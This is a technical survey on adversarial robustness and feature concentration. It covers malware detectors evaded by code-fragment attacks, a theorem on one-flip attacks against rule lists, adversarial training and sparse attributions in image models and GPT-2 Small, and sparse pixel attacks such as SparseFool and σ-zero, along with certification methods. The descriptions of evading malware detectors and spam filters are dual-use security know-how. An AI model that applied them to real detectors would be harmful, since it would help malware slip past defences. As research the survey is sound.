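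Melis and colleagues trained five classifiers on the Drebin apps, which date from 2010 to 2012, and again on Tesseract, a collection of 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Four were linear: the standard SVM, Sec-SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression. The fifth was an SVM with a curved decision boundary (SVM-RBF). The attacker knew each model fully but could only add features. Without an attack, Sec-SVM again detected slightly less malware, but the attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to fool it.

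For each of 1,000 malicious apps, they compared evenness with a robustness score that averages $e^{-\text{loss}}$ over attacks of increasing size. The score is near 1 if the detector stays confident that the app is malware and near 0 if the attack easily succeeds. The table gives the Pearson correlation between this score and $\mathcal{E}_1$, which is computed with an attribution method called Integrated Gradients.

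| Classifier | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Standard SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| SVM-RBF | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |

All ten correlations are positive, but they vary a lot. The correlation for ridge regression on Tesseract is too weak to be of much use, and it drops to 0.10 with $\mathcal{E}_2$.

The results also depended on the attribution method. The simplest method, the plain gradient, is the same for every app in a linear model, so it cannot account for why one app is easier to disguise than another. For SVM-RBF, the Pearson correlation between the gradient's evenness and robustness was almost zero on Drebin (0.04) and strongly negative on Tesseract (−0.78). Gradient\*Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, so features the app lacks get zero attribution. Integrated Gradients averages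 the gradient along a straight path from an empty app to the real one, then multiplies by the feature's value. The two methods give identical results for the linear classifiers.

Two malicious apps show the pattern and some of its limits. The first belongs to the FakeInstaller family, which sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. SVM-RBF gave 10.35% of the total attribution to the permission to send messages, whereas Sec-SVM gave no feature more than 3.51%. An attacker had to add at least 31 features to get the app past Sec-SVM, and considerably fewer to get it past SVM-RBF. For the second app, from the Plankton family, SVM-RBF spread attribution more evenly and gave no feature more than 1.89%. The attacker had to add 31 features to get this app past SVM-RBF and 39 to get it past Sec-SVM.

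Under Sec-SVM, however, $\mathcal{E}_1$ was lower for Plankton (63%) than for FakeInstaller (73%), although Plankton was harder to disguise. The likely reason is that Plankton had more features with non-zero attributions. The published shares imply a little over 200, compared with about 43 for FakeInstaller. Both measures adjust for $m$, so they describe how evenly the evidence is spread but not the total amount, which an attacker has to overcome.

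Another puzzle is that the attacker in these tests only added features, and a feature that the original app lacks has no Gradient\*Input attribution. Even attributions among the features already present are at best an indirect guide to what an attacker could add. Apps with many suspicious features may tend to have both even attributions and high scores, and an attacker must add more features to cancel a high score.

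### Realistic attacks and newer apps

These tests count changed features, but an attacker may not care about that number. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors, including the standard SVM and Sec-SVM, on Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. The attacker copied code fragments from harmless apps into malware without changing what the malware does. The attacker could see the detector's verdict on up to 20 versions of each app, but not its weights or scores. To plan the changes, the attacker trained a substitute detector on separate data.

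The table shows the percentage of malware that evaded detection when the substitute was the same type as the target, averaged over three ways of turning apps into features.

| Attack | Standard SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT (learned strategy) | 99.1 | 98.2 |
| APG (greedy choice of fragments) | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| EvadeDroid | 84.0 | 73.5 |
| AdvDroidZero | 73.5 | 53.6 |
| Random choice of fragments | 74.2 | 54.3 |

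Spreading the weights evenly helped against the three weaker attacks but made practically no difference against the two strongest. This is consistent with the earlier results, because capping the weights raises the number of changes an attacker needs, and these attackers were limited mainly by how often they could query the detector. Needing 15 changes instead of two hardly hinders an attacker who can easily paste in more harmless code.

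Sec-SVM had a clearer advantage after adversarial training against too narrow an attack. McFadden and colleagues retrained the detectors on malware altered by APG, then attacked them with a version of REPLICANT that had full access to the detector's scores. REPLICANT evaded the standard SVM 99.9% of the time and Sec-SVM 48.4%. When they also trained the detectors against REPLICANT, its success rate fell below 10% for both, and the advantage of even weights nearly disappeared.

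That protection depended on the attacker having no new code fragments. In a separate test, the developers trained the detectors on half of the available fragments. REPLICANT's average success rate was 8.7% when it was limited to the same half and 91.3% when it could use all of them.

Harmless apps and malware also change over time without anyone targeting a particular detector. In the first month after training, the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 81.7 for the standard SVM and 78.7 for Sec-SVM. Over three years, the scores averaged 25.8 and 24.7, so spreading the weights did not prevent the decline. Adversarial training with REPLICANT raised Sec-SVM's three-year average to 32.2 but cut its first-month score to 60.8.

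### Why one change can defeat a rule list

Some models, such as rule lists, rely on few features by design. A rule list is a chain of if-then-else rules in which the first rule whose condition holds determines the output. People can follow it by hand, and regulators may prefer it for lending or criminal justice. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proved that under fairly mild conditions a few changes to each input are enough to ruin a rule list's accuracy.

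The theorem covers yes-or-no features and two labels, 0 and 1. Suppose the first rule predicts 0, and let $I$ be the position of the first rule that predicts 1. Each rule predicts the majority label among the examples it catches, and each condition joins at most $l$ tests with "and". At least one possible input must reach rule $I$ and satisfy it. If an attacker may flip up to $l + I - 1$ features in each of $n$ examples, the error rate rises by at least

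$$\frac{n_+ - \bar n_+}{n},$$

where $n_+$ is the number of examples labelled 1 and $\bar n_+$ is the number of those caught before rule $I$. If half of the examples have label 1 and the early rules catch none of them, the error rate rises by at least 50 percentage points.

The proof shows that the attacker can force a wrong answer for every example caught at rule $I$ or later. If the example's label is 1, the attacker satisfies the first rule with at most $l$ flips, so the list predicts 0. If the label is 0, the attacker satisfies rule $I$ with at most $l$ flips and uses up to one more flip for each of the $I-1$ earlier rules, so that none of them catches the example first.

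When each rule tests a single feature, one flip is enough. The example has already passed the early rules, and flipping the feature that rule $I$ tests cannot trigger any of them. (If an earlier rule had the same condition as rule $I$, nothing could ever reach rule $I$, which the theorem rules out.) Consider a spam filter with two rules and a default:

1. If the sender is in the address book, deliver the email.
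2. Otherwise, if the email contains "winner", block it.
3. Otherwise, deliver it.

Suppose that 40 of 100 emails come from known senders and are all legitimate. Another 30 contain "winner", and 28 of those are spam. Of the remaining 30, three are spam. The filter makes five mistakes on these emails. If an attacker can change one feature of each email, forging a known sender's address gets the 28 blocked spam emails delivered, and adding "winner" gets the 27 legitimate emails in the last group blocked. The filter then makes 60 mistakes, an increase of 55. The theorem guarantees an increase of at least 31.

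This result does not depend on the number of rules. As long as the conditions hold, a list with a thousand single-feature rules is as exposed to one flip as a list with two. The list is vulnerable because one test can decide the output regardless of other evidence, so a long rule list can use many features and still have no redundancy. The theorem also does not compare rule lists with other kinds of model, so it cannot show that replacing a rule list with a larger model would help.

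A more serious objection is that a flip may change the correct answer. Hsu and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model's output differs from the original label, because they can't know the true label of an altered example. This is reasonable for the spam filter, since a spam message with a forged sender's address is still spam. But one of their datasets, COMPAS, is used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. A model may well be right to change its prediction when the number of prior offences changes. Defendants also can't easily edit their criminal records. The theorem therefore measures how sensitive a rule list is to flips, which may greatly overstate its vulnerability to a real attacker.

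The effect is large in practice, with the same caveat. Hsu and colleagues trained sparse decision trees, at most four tests deep, on COMPAS and two credit datasets, and attacked each tree separately with one flip per example. Accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points for all but one of the trees.

### Switching to another model that is just as good

Their remedy is to keep many simple models in reserve. Many models that use different features can often reach nearly the same accuracy on a dataset, and researchers call this collection a Rashomon set. In the main robustness experiment, the sets for the six datasets ranged from about 100,000 to 1.5 million decision trees. If an attack defeats the tree in use, the operator can switch to another one without retraining.

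Switching helps only if the new model disagrees with the old one on the attacked inputs. The error rates of two models on those inputs can differ by no more than the share on which the models disagree. For linear models, Hsu and colleagues worked out the effect exactly. An $\ell_2$ attack of size $\eta$ on a model with weights $\hat w$ moves each input straight against those weights. Another model with weights $w$ then loses

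$$\eta\,\|w\|_2 \cos(w, \hat w)$$

from its margin on every example, where the cosine is 1 if the two sets of weights point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The earlier pair of models, one relying on a single strong feature and the other on a hundred weak ones, is the extreme case. An attack on the first changes only the strong feature, which the second ignores. The redundancy that neither model has alone is available to someone who holds both.

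Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree and tested the others on the same altered examples. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on ordinary data tended to classify the altered examples more accurately, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six datasets. The correlation was lower on the other two, where the sets of trees may have been less diverse. They also tested ten image classifiers that base their decisions on named concepts. An attack cut the targeted classifier's accuracy from 97% to 44%, while the other nine averaged 62% on the same images. Switching to another classifier therefore recovered about 18 points on average, roughly a third of the loss.

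An attacker who knows about the reserve models could try to fool several at once. Hsu and colleagues tested this with up to ten trees, and the attack became less effective on each tree as the number of trees grew. But each tree was trained on only 100 examples, and the search was too slow to test more than ten trees. They also didn't test the easier option of waiting for the switch and then attacking the new model. Each tree is still fragile on its own, and the malware results show how much an attacker can learn from 20 verdicts.

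Revealing many models makes the training data less private. A single sparse tree can hold only a little information about its training data, at most an amount proportional to the number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of features, but several trees together hold more. Hsu and colleagues ran an attack that reconstructs training examples from published trees, using training sets of 100 examples and up to 200 trees. Its errors fell as they released more trees. Switching between models is useful because the trees differ, but the attack also did better with trees chosen to differ from one another than with trees similar to the best one.

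Sparsity protected the data only when few trees were public. The tree with the fewest leaves revealed less than the one with the most, but as more trees were released, the sparse ones came to reveal more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that organizations keep a diverse set of models for their own use and limit how many they disclose. Disclosing fewer models would also limit what an outside auditor can examine.

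## Image and text models trained against attacks come to use fewer features

Spam filters and malware detectors are easier to evade when they rely mostly on a few features. Experiments on image classifiers seem to suggest the opposite. When developers train a classifier on attacked images, its decisions depend on fewer pixels, and a language model trained in a similar way uses fewer internal features. But this training mostly prepares a model for an attacker who changes every input value slightly, so it matters how well the trained classifiers resist an attacker who completely changes a dozen pixels.

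### Useful features that are easy to alter

An image classifier can learn any pattern that goes with a label, including patterns too faint for a person to see. Two papers from 2019, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras and colleagues) and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues), argue that adversarial examples exist because ordinary training makes classifiers rely heavily on such patterns. A feature is non-robust if it predicts the label well on ordinary data but a small change to the image can make it indicate the wrong label. A robust feature still predicts the label after small changes. The shape of a dog's ears is robust, while a faint texture in its fur probably isn't.

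*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) describes an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues that supports this. They altered images slightly so that a classifier got them wrong, relabelled each image with the classifier's wrong answer, and trained a new classifier on the result. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with cats labelled "dog", for example. Yet the new classifier got a fair share of unaltered images right. It could only have learned to do so from the alterations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in pictures of real dogs.

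Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out why adversarial training would discard such features in a model with a single layer of weights, such as logistic regression. Suppose feature $i$ averages $a_i$ in one class and $-a_i$ in the other, with $a_i$ positive. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move it by $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong class, so on attacked data it averages only $a_i - \varepsilon$ in the right direction. If $a_i$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the feature now points to the wrong class on average, and training reduces its weight. More precisely, if the feature is independent of the others within each class and its weight already has the right sign, the weight grows in one training step by an average of at most

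$$\bar g\,(a_i - \varepsilon),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average slope of the loss on attacked examples and is never negative.

In the earlier linear example, the strong feature had value 1 and each weak feature had value 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the strong feature's weight can grow by up to $0.8\bar g$ in a step, while a weak feature's weight shrinks by at least $0.1\bar g$. A weight of exactly zero still grows, so the weights of weak features tend to end up near zero but not exactly zero. The result describes one average training step, which is much easier to analyze than the final weights.

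"Weak" here means small compared with the attack, and a weak feature can still be an excellent predictor. If a pixel is 0.01 brighter than average in every picture of a dog and 0.01 darker in every picture of a cat, it distinguishes the two perfectly. But an attacker who can shift pixels by 0.02 can make the pixel in any dog picture match the one in a cat picture, and vice versa. Adversarial training would therefore discard this pixel, even though someone selecting features for accuracy would keep it.

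### Sparser attributions

In a single-layer model, a feature's attribution under Integrated Gradients is proportional to its weight times its distance from a baseline value, so sparse weights give sparse attributions. Chalasani and colleagues tested whether the same happens in deep networks, where no such formula holds. They measured how concentrated the attributions were with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a few features account for most of the attribution. For comparison, they trained other models with ordinary training plus an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index over plain training, with the loss of ordinary accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

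| Dataset | Type of model | Adversarial training ($\ell_\infty$) | $\ell_1$ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Deep network | 0.06 (0.8) | 0.004 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Deep network | 0.06 (4.7) | 0.008 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | Deep network | 0.081 (0.57) | 0.022 (1.51) |
| Mushroom (table of traits) | Logistic regression | 0.06 (2.5) | 0.06 (2.6) |
| Spambase (email statistics) | Logistic regression | 0.17 (0.9) | 0.15 (0.1) |

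For logistic regression, adversarial training and the $\ell_1$ penalty are nearly equivalent, as the linear theory predicts. In the deep networks, the $\ell_1$ penalty had very little effect, probably because it acts on connections throughout the network, whereas adversarial training acts on the inputs themselves. A network can lose most of its connections while every input still affects the output.

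### What adversarial training penalizes in a network

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, from October 2026, Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. The idea carries over from linear models, with the gradient in place of the weights. If an attacker can move each input value by a very small $\varepsilon$, the output $f(x)$ moves by at most about $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$, because $\ell_1$ is the dual norm of $\ell_\infty$. Training that penalizes the effect of the attack therefore penalizes the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient.

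The theorem makes this exact in a limit. The number of training examples and the number of hidden units both grow without bound, while the attack size and the weight decay (a standard penalty on squared weights) shrink to zero together. The trained networks then approach a classifier that makes as few errors as the data allow, in the sense of the training loss. Among all classifiers that do equally well, it minimizes

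$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures how large a network's weights must be to compute $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack size. For a linear model the gradient is $w$ everywhere, and the expression becomes $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$. This is close to the elastic net, which squares the second term. In a network the gradient differs from image to image, so the penalty favours sparsity in each image's gradient separately.

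Lunk and colleagues showed this selection in a small example with points on a plane. They assigned the labels inside a central square by coin flip, so accuracy was no reason to put the boundary in one place rather than another. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary through the square. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks produced one that ran largely parallel to the axes, so only one of the two coordinates mattered at a time. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks produced a roughly diagonal boundary, for which both coordinates mattered.

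The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual method only for particular loss functions. It does not cover deep networks or attacks of a fixed size. The experiments measured how sparse the gradients were using the Hoyer score, which is higher for sparser gradients. On the task of telling frogs from ships, networks with 4,096 hidden units scored about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the variant. In deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the score was higher when training used larger attacks.

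These gradients are still far from strictly sparse. A long list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve also has a Hoyer score of about 0.2. Very few entries in the deep networks' gradients were exactly zero, though far more were close to zero after adversarial training. The effect also appears to depend on the kind of attack, as the theory predicts. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks left the Hoyer score about the same or slightly lower, and weight decay alone barely changed it.

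### Fewer features and smaller circuits in GPT-2 Small

Words can't be changed by small amounts, so small dense attacks on a language model have to change something else. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, attacked the embeddings of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. An embedding is the list of numbers the model uses to represent a token (a word or part of a word). The attacker could move every ordinary token's embedding by an $\ell_2$ distance of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. This requires access to the model's internals.

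Elimadi trained seven versions of the same published model on a billion more tokens each, one in the ordinary way and six with attacks mixed in. The attack raised the ordinary version's prediction loss by 1.64 and the most robust version's by 0.36. The main test was indirect object identification, in which a model given "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to" should continue with "Ann". All seven versions got more than 99% of such prompts right, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain differences in how they did the task.

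Elimadi counted internal features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which express a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case one of 12,288. At the names and the final word of the prompts, 1,196 SAE features were active in the robust model and 1,612 in the ordinary one. Attribution was spread about as evenly over the active features in both models. In the robust model, 23% of the active features (276) accounted for 90% of the total attribution, compared with 21% (343) in the ordinary one.

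Circuits gave a more complicated picture. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components. Elimadi ranked them by estimated importance to the task and kept the top $k$ as they were. Every other edge received the value it would have carried if the two names in the prompt had been swapped. Let $Y$ be the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. The faithfulness of the circuit is

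$$F(k) = \frac{Y_{\text{circuit}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{normal}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}}.$$

Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit does no better than the model with every edge swapped, and 1 if the circuit fully recovers the model's normal behaviour. For example, if $Y$ is 4 normally, −4 with every edge swapped and 2.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is $6.4/8$, or 80%. The table shows how many edges each model needed.

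| Faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

A fairly small circuit recovers most of the ordinary model's behaviour, but the last tenth is spread over thousands of edges. The robust model needs more edges than the ordinary one to reach 70%, but almost no more to get from there to 90%. Every adversarially trained version needed fewer edges than the ordinary model to reach 90% and 95%, and so did the robust model in a second pair trained on different text. In that second pair, the robust model also needed fewer edges to reach 70%, with 512 against the ordinary model's 1,000. Elimadi tried only a coarse series of circuit sizes, so the ordinary model's true figure could be anywhere from 513 to 1,000. Elimadi also argues that a subgraph below 85% faithfulness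 reproduces the behaviour too poorly to count as a circuit.

The single-layer analysis and the one-hidden-layer theorem do not explain this result, because the attacks were $\ell_2$ attacks, which did not concentrate gradients in the image experiments. Elimadi instead cites earlier work suggesting that robust models store fewer features and so have less superposition. A smaller circuit might be more vulnerable to an attacker who can disable particular edges, but the robustness tests here did not check this because they only moved embeddings.

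### How to fool a classifier with a few pixels

Several attacks directly test whether an image model that relies on few features is vulnerable to changes in a few pixels. Finding the smallest number of pixels that fools a network is intractable in general, so each attack uses a shortcut. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) exploits the fact that a network's decision boundary is often nearly flat close to an image. The attacker needs the network's gradients.

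1. Find a nearby image just across the boundary, using a dense $\ell_2$ attack.
2. At that image, compute the gradient of the new class's score minus the old one's. This gives a list of weights $w$ that describes a flat approximation of the boundary.
3. Go back to the original image and change the value with the largest $|w_i|$, either until the image reaches the flat boundary or until the value hits its limit (0 or 255).
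4. If the image has not reached the boundary, do the same with the next largest weight, and so on.
5. Check the result on the real network. If the boundary curved away and the label has not changed, start again from the altered image.

Suppose the weights are $(4, 2, 1)$, the margin is 3, and each value can move by 0.5. Changing the first value removes 2 from the margin and changing the second removes 1, so two changes are enough. This is the attack on a linear model with limited feature values, repeated as many times as the curvature requires.

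The limits in step 3 are essential. An earlier method that ignored them fooled an ImageNet classifier almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but it used colour values outside the valid range. When Modas and colleagues clipped those values to the range, the method's success rate fell to 13%. SparseFool fooled four ImageNet classifiers on every image while changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels. It doesn't need to change each pixel drastically either. In a test on 100 images, Modas and colleagues found that limiting each value to a change of about 25 out of 255 hardly increased the number of pixels required.

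Later attacks are stronger. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. It picks a fixed number of pixels at random and sets each to an extreme colour. It then repeatedly swaps some of them for others, fewer as the search goes on, and keeps a swap only if it lowers the score of the correct class relative to its closest rival. When allowed to change 50 of the roughly 150,000 colour values in an ImageNet photo, it defeated one standard classifier on 93% of images, compared with 44% for SparseFool, even though SparseFool uses the classifier's parameters.

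Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, return to gradients. A count of changed values has no useful gradient, so they replace it with the smooth sum

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

If values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 counts as almost 1 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. Minimizing the sum of these counts alone leaves many tiny changes, so after each step the attack resets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold when the image fools the network and lowers it otherwise.

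### How adversarially trained classifiers fare

Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks gives only slight protection against these methods. Modas trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against the usual $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 8/255 and then ran SparseFool on it. The attack still succeeded on every image, but the median share of changed pixels rose from 1.27% to 2.44%, or from 13 to 25 pixels out of 1,024. The attack also ran faster, probably because adversarial training flattens the decision boundary, which makes SparseFool's flat approximation of it more accurate.

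Even these figures overstate how robust the classifiers are, because SparseFool changes more pixels than it needs to. A much slower attack fooled the ordinary version of this network by changing about two pixels. The stronger σ-zero attack gives a better estimate of how many changes an adversarially trained classifier can withstand. In the table, a change means altering one of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

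| Trained against | Median changes needed | Fooled with 24 changes | Fooled with 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks (2019) | 11 | 77% | 95% |
| $\ell_2$ attacks (2020) | 15 | 75% | 98% |
| $\ell_1$ attacks (2021) | 32 | 39% | 73% |
| $\ell_1$ attacks (2023) | 20 | 55% | 83% |

Cinà and colleagues attacked the first of these classifiers with no limit on the number of changes. SparseFool succeeded on only 56% of images, while σ-zero succeeded on all of them, so testing with SparseFool alone would have badly overestimated the classifier's robustness. A stronger attack might lower the medians further, and only a certificate against $\ell_0$ attacks could rule that out.

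Results on ImageNet are less consistent. Fooling an ordinary classifier took a median of 5 changed values, while the medians for three classifiers that the same paper lists as robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks were 3, 13 and 23. The comparison is rough because the networks have different designs, and because an image that a classifier already gets wrong counts as needing no changes, which lowers the median for less accurate classifiers.

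Training against $\ell_1$ attacks helps more, as expected, because these attacks resemble $\ell_0$ attacks with limited feature values. The benefit depends on how closely the test matches the training. When Croce and colleagues let their attack change 24 colour values, the error rate was 63% for a classifier trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and 38% for one trained against $\ell_1$ attacks. When they let it change 24 whole pixels, the rates were 86% and 81%. A pixel has three colour values, so the second attack can make a total change up to three times as large, well beyond the changes used in the $\ell_1$ training. Even the best classifier in the table above can be fooled on half of the images by changing about 1% of the values.

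Sparse attacks easily fool the classifiers with concentrated gradients, but they also fool ordinary classifiers. In the one comparison that kept the network design the same, adversarial training roughly doubled the number of pixels SparseFool had to change. It is therefore hard to argue that concentrated gradients made the classifier weaker.

### Whether concentration makes a model robust

In these experiments, developers trained models to resist attacks, and the models came to use fewer features. Elimadi's comparison is the best controlled, because the models started from the same weights and trained on the same text in the same order. These results don't show that forcing a model to use fewer features would make it robust.

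Measures of concentration ignore scale. Suppose two classifiers are linear near some image, each with a margin of 2. One has the fully concentrated gradient $(10, 0, 0, 0)$ and the other has the perfectly even gradient $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. Changing every value by 0.2 can bring the first to its boundary, while the second withstands any change below 0.5 per value. Changing a single value by 0.2 is also enough for the first, while the second requires a change of 2. Adversarial training avoids this weakness because it shrinks the gradient as well as concentrating it. Lunk and colleagues found a much lower average $\ell_1$ norm even in networks trained against very small attacks. This may be why SparseFool had to change more pixels after adversarial training, since the largest entries of a gradient can shrink even as their share of the total grows.

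Which features the model loses also matters. Adversarial training removes features that a small change to the input can reverse, however well they predict the label. A developer who prunes for accuracy would keep those features and might drop robust ones that look redundant. Ozfatura and colleagues found that using the right subset of internal features can help, but the benefit came from the choice of features and not from concentration, which would be the same for a random subset of equal size.

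Robustness can also change without a change in concentration. Training the CIFAR-10 networks against $\ell_2$ attacks changed their robust accuracy and the size of their gradients, but their Hoyer score stayed about the same.

Chalasani and colleagues showed that, for single-layer models, adding a penalty for how much the attributions could shift under the worst small change to the input is exactly equivalent to adversarial training. Integrated Gradients computed between an input and its altered version add up to the change in the loss. Under the worst $\ell_\infty$ change, every feature's contribution raises the loss, so no contributions cancel and the total shift in attribution equals the rise in the loss. Adding this rise to the ordinary loss gives the loss on the attacked input, which is what adversarial training minimizes. A penalty that only favored short explanations would have no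 such guarantee, because a decision can be attributed to a single feature and still change when that feature moves slightly.

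## What can be proved when few features matter

Proofs of robustness against dense and sparse attacks are easier for models with opposite properties. A proof against dense attacks, which change every feature slightly, must show that the combined effects cannot cancel the margin. This is easier if the model ignores most features. A proof against sparse attacks, which make large changes to a few features, must show that the decision survives without those features, whichever they are, so it helps if many other features carry the same information.

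The two linear models compared earlier illustrate the conflict. The model with a single strong feature has the better guarantee against uniform shifts, but if feature values are limited, the model with a hundred weak features has the better guarantee against changes to a few features.

### Certified radii and sparse principal components

A certified radius is an attack size below which no attack can change the prediction on a given input. For a linear model, it is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, as derived earlier. Steunou uses this radius to compare two ways of compressing an image before classifying it. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the pixels with a smaller set of numbers, called components, each a weighted sum of the pixels. It chooses the weights to preserve as much of the variation between images as possible, and most pixels usually get some weight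 in every component. Sparse PCA adds a constraint that pushes most weights to zero. On the MNIST digits, Steunou kept about 5% of the weights nonzero.

Let $W$ hold the pixel weights of the components, and let $u$ hold the weights that a linear classifier puts on the components. The weights on the original pixels are then $W^\top u$, and an input with margin $m$ has the certified radii

$$\varepsilon_\infty = \frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|_1}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 = \frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|_2}.$$

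With more than two classes, one computes a radius against each rival class and takes the smallest.

Suppose a classifier uses a single component and has a margin of 1. The component may spread its weight over 100 pixels or concentrate it on four. Either way, the weight vector has length 1, as both kinds of PCA require.

| Certified radius | 100 pixels, weight 0.1 each | 4 pixels, weight 0.5 each |
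|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift ($\ell_\infty$) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Straight-line distance ($\ell_2$) | 1 | 1 |
| Total change ($\ell_1$) | 10 | 2 |

The sparse component multiplies the $\ell_\infty$ radius by five and divides the $\ell_1$ radius by five. The definitions do not guarantee that sparsity also enlarges the $\ell_2$ radius, although Steunou argues that it does, by shrinking the entries of $W$. Each component's squared weights add up to 1 whether or not the component is sparse. Ordinary components are at right angles to one another, so $W^\top u$ has the same $\ell_2$ length as $u$. Sparse components may not be at right angles, in which case $W^\top u$ can be longer than $u$.

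In the experiments, Steunou fed the components into a small network with two hidden layers. On MNIST, a one-step $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.1 cut accuracy to below 80% with ordinary PCA, while accuracy with sparse PCA stayed above 95%. At size 0.2, accuracy was close to random guessing with ordinary PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. Under small $\ell_2$ attacks on the same images, the two methods performed similarly, and sparse PCA did better only as the attacks grew. These results are consistent with the certificates but not covered by them, because the network after the projection was not linear. Steunou did not test attacks with an $\ell_0$ or $\ell_1$ budget, where the table suggests that sparse PCA could do worse.

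### Sparsity inside a network

For a network, a Lipschitz constant can replace the dual norm. This is a number $L$ such that a change of size $e$ in the input never moves the score by more than $Le$, so the margin divided by $L$ is a certified radius. The usual way to find $L$ is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. This often makes $L$ far too large, and the certified radius far too small, because the product allows for the worst case occurring in every layer at once.

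*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) derives a tighter certificate from sparse activations. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If a unit stays at zero for every input near the original one, it cannot pass on any change, so a bound that covers only those inputs can leave it out.

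A network with two such units shows the gain. Let its score be

$$f(x) = \max(x_1, 0) - \max(10x_2 - 5,\, 0),$$

and take the input $(2, 0)$, which scores 2. A bound that counts both units gives $L = \sqrt{1^2 + 10^2} \approx 10.05$ and a certified $\ell_2$ radius of about 0.2. But the second unit stays off until $x_2$ reaches 0.5, and up to that point the score can change no faster than $x_1$. This certifies a radius of 0.5. The smallest attack that brings the score to zero has size 0.70, so the second certificate is still cautious but much closer to the truth.

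Sparse connections also make exact proofs faster. An exact verifier either proves that no attack within the budget works or finds one that does. If an attack could switch a ReLU on or off, the verifier may have to consider both cases, so each such unit can double the number of combinations. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) made networks easier to verify by removing connections, which leaves the verifier with fewer variables. The researchers trained MNIST classifiers against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.1, then tried to prove that each prediction was safe from them.

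| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Images proved robust | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 s |
| With an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| With the penalty and small weights removed | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |

The verifier had an hour for each of 100 images on the first network and two minutes per image on the others. The first network may well have withstood attacks on most images, but the verifier usually ran out of time before it could prove this, so these figures do not mean that the sparse networks were four or five times as robust. Xiao and colleagues then added a training penalty on units that an attack could switch on or off, which raised the proved share to 94.33% and cut the average time to half a second.

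### Randomized ablation

To certify robustness against sparse attacks, one can hide most of the features and check that the decision survives. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, turned this idea into a form of randomized smoothing:

1. Pick $k$ of the $d$ features at random and replace the rest with a marker for "missing" that the classifier can tell apart from any real value.
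2. Ask a base classifier, trained on such incomplete inputs, to label what remains.
3. Repeat this thousands of times with new random choices and return the most common label.
4. Estimate that label's share of the votes from a further 10,000 samples, and take a cautious lower limit on it.

Suppose an attacker alters $\rho$ features. Any sample that leaves out all of them is the same as it was before the attack and gets the same vote. The attack can therefore change a label's share by at most the probability that a sample contains an altered feature,

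$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

If a label's share is above $0.5 + \Delta$, it keeps its majority whatever the attacker does to the $\rho$ features.

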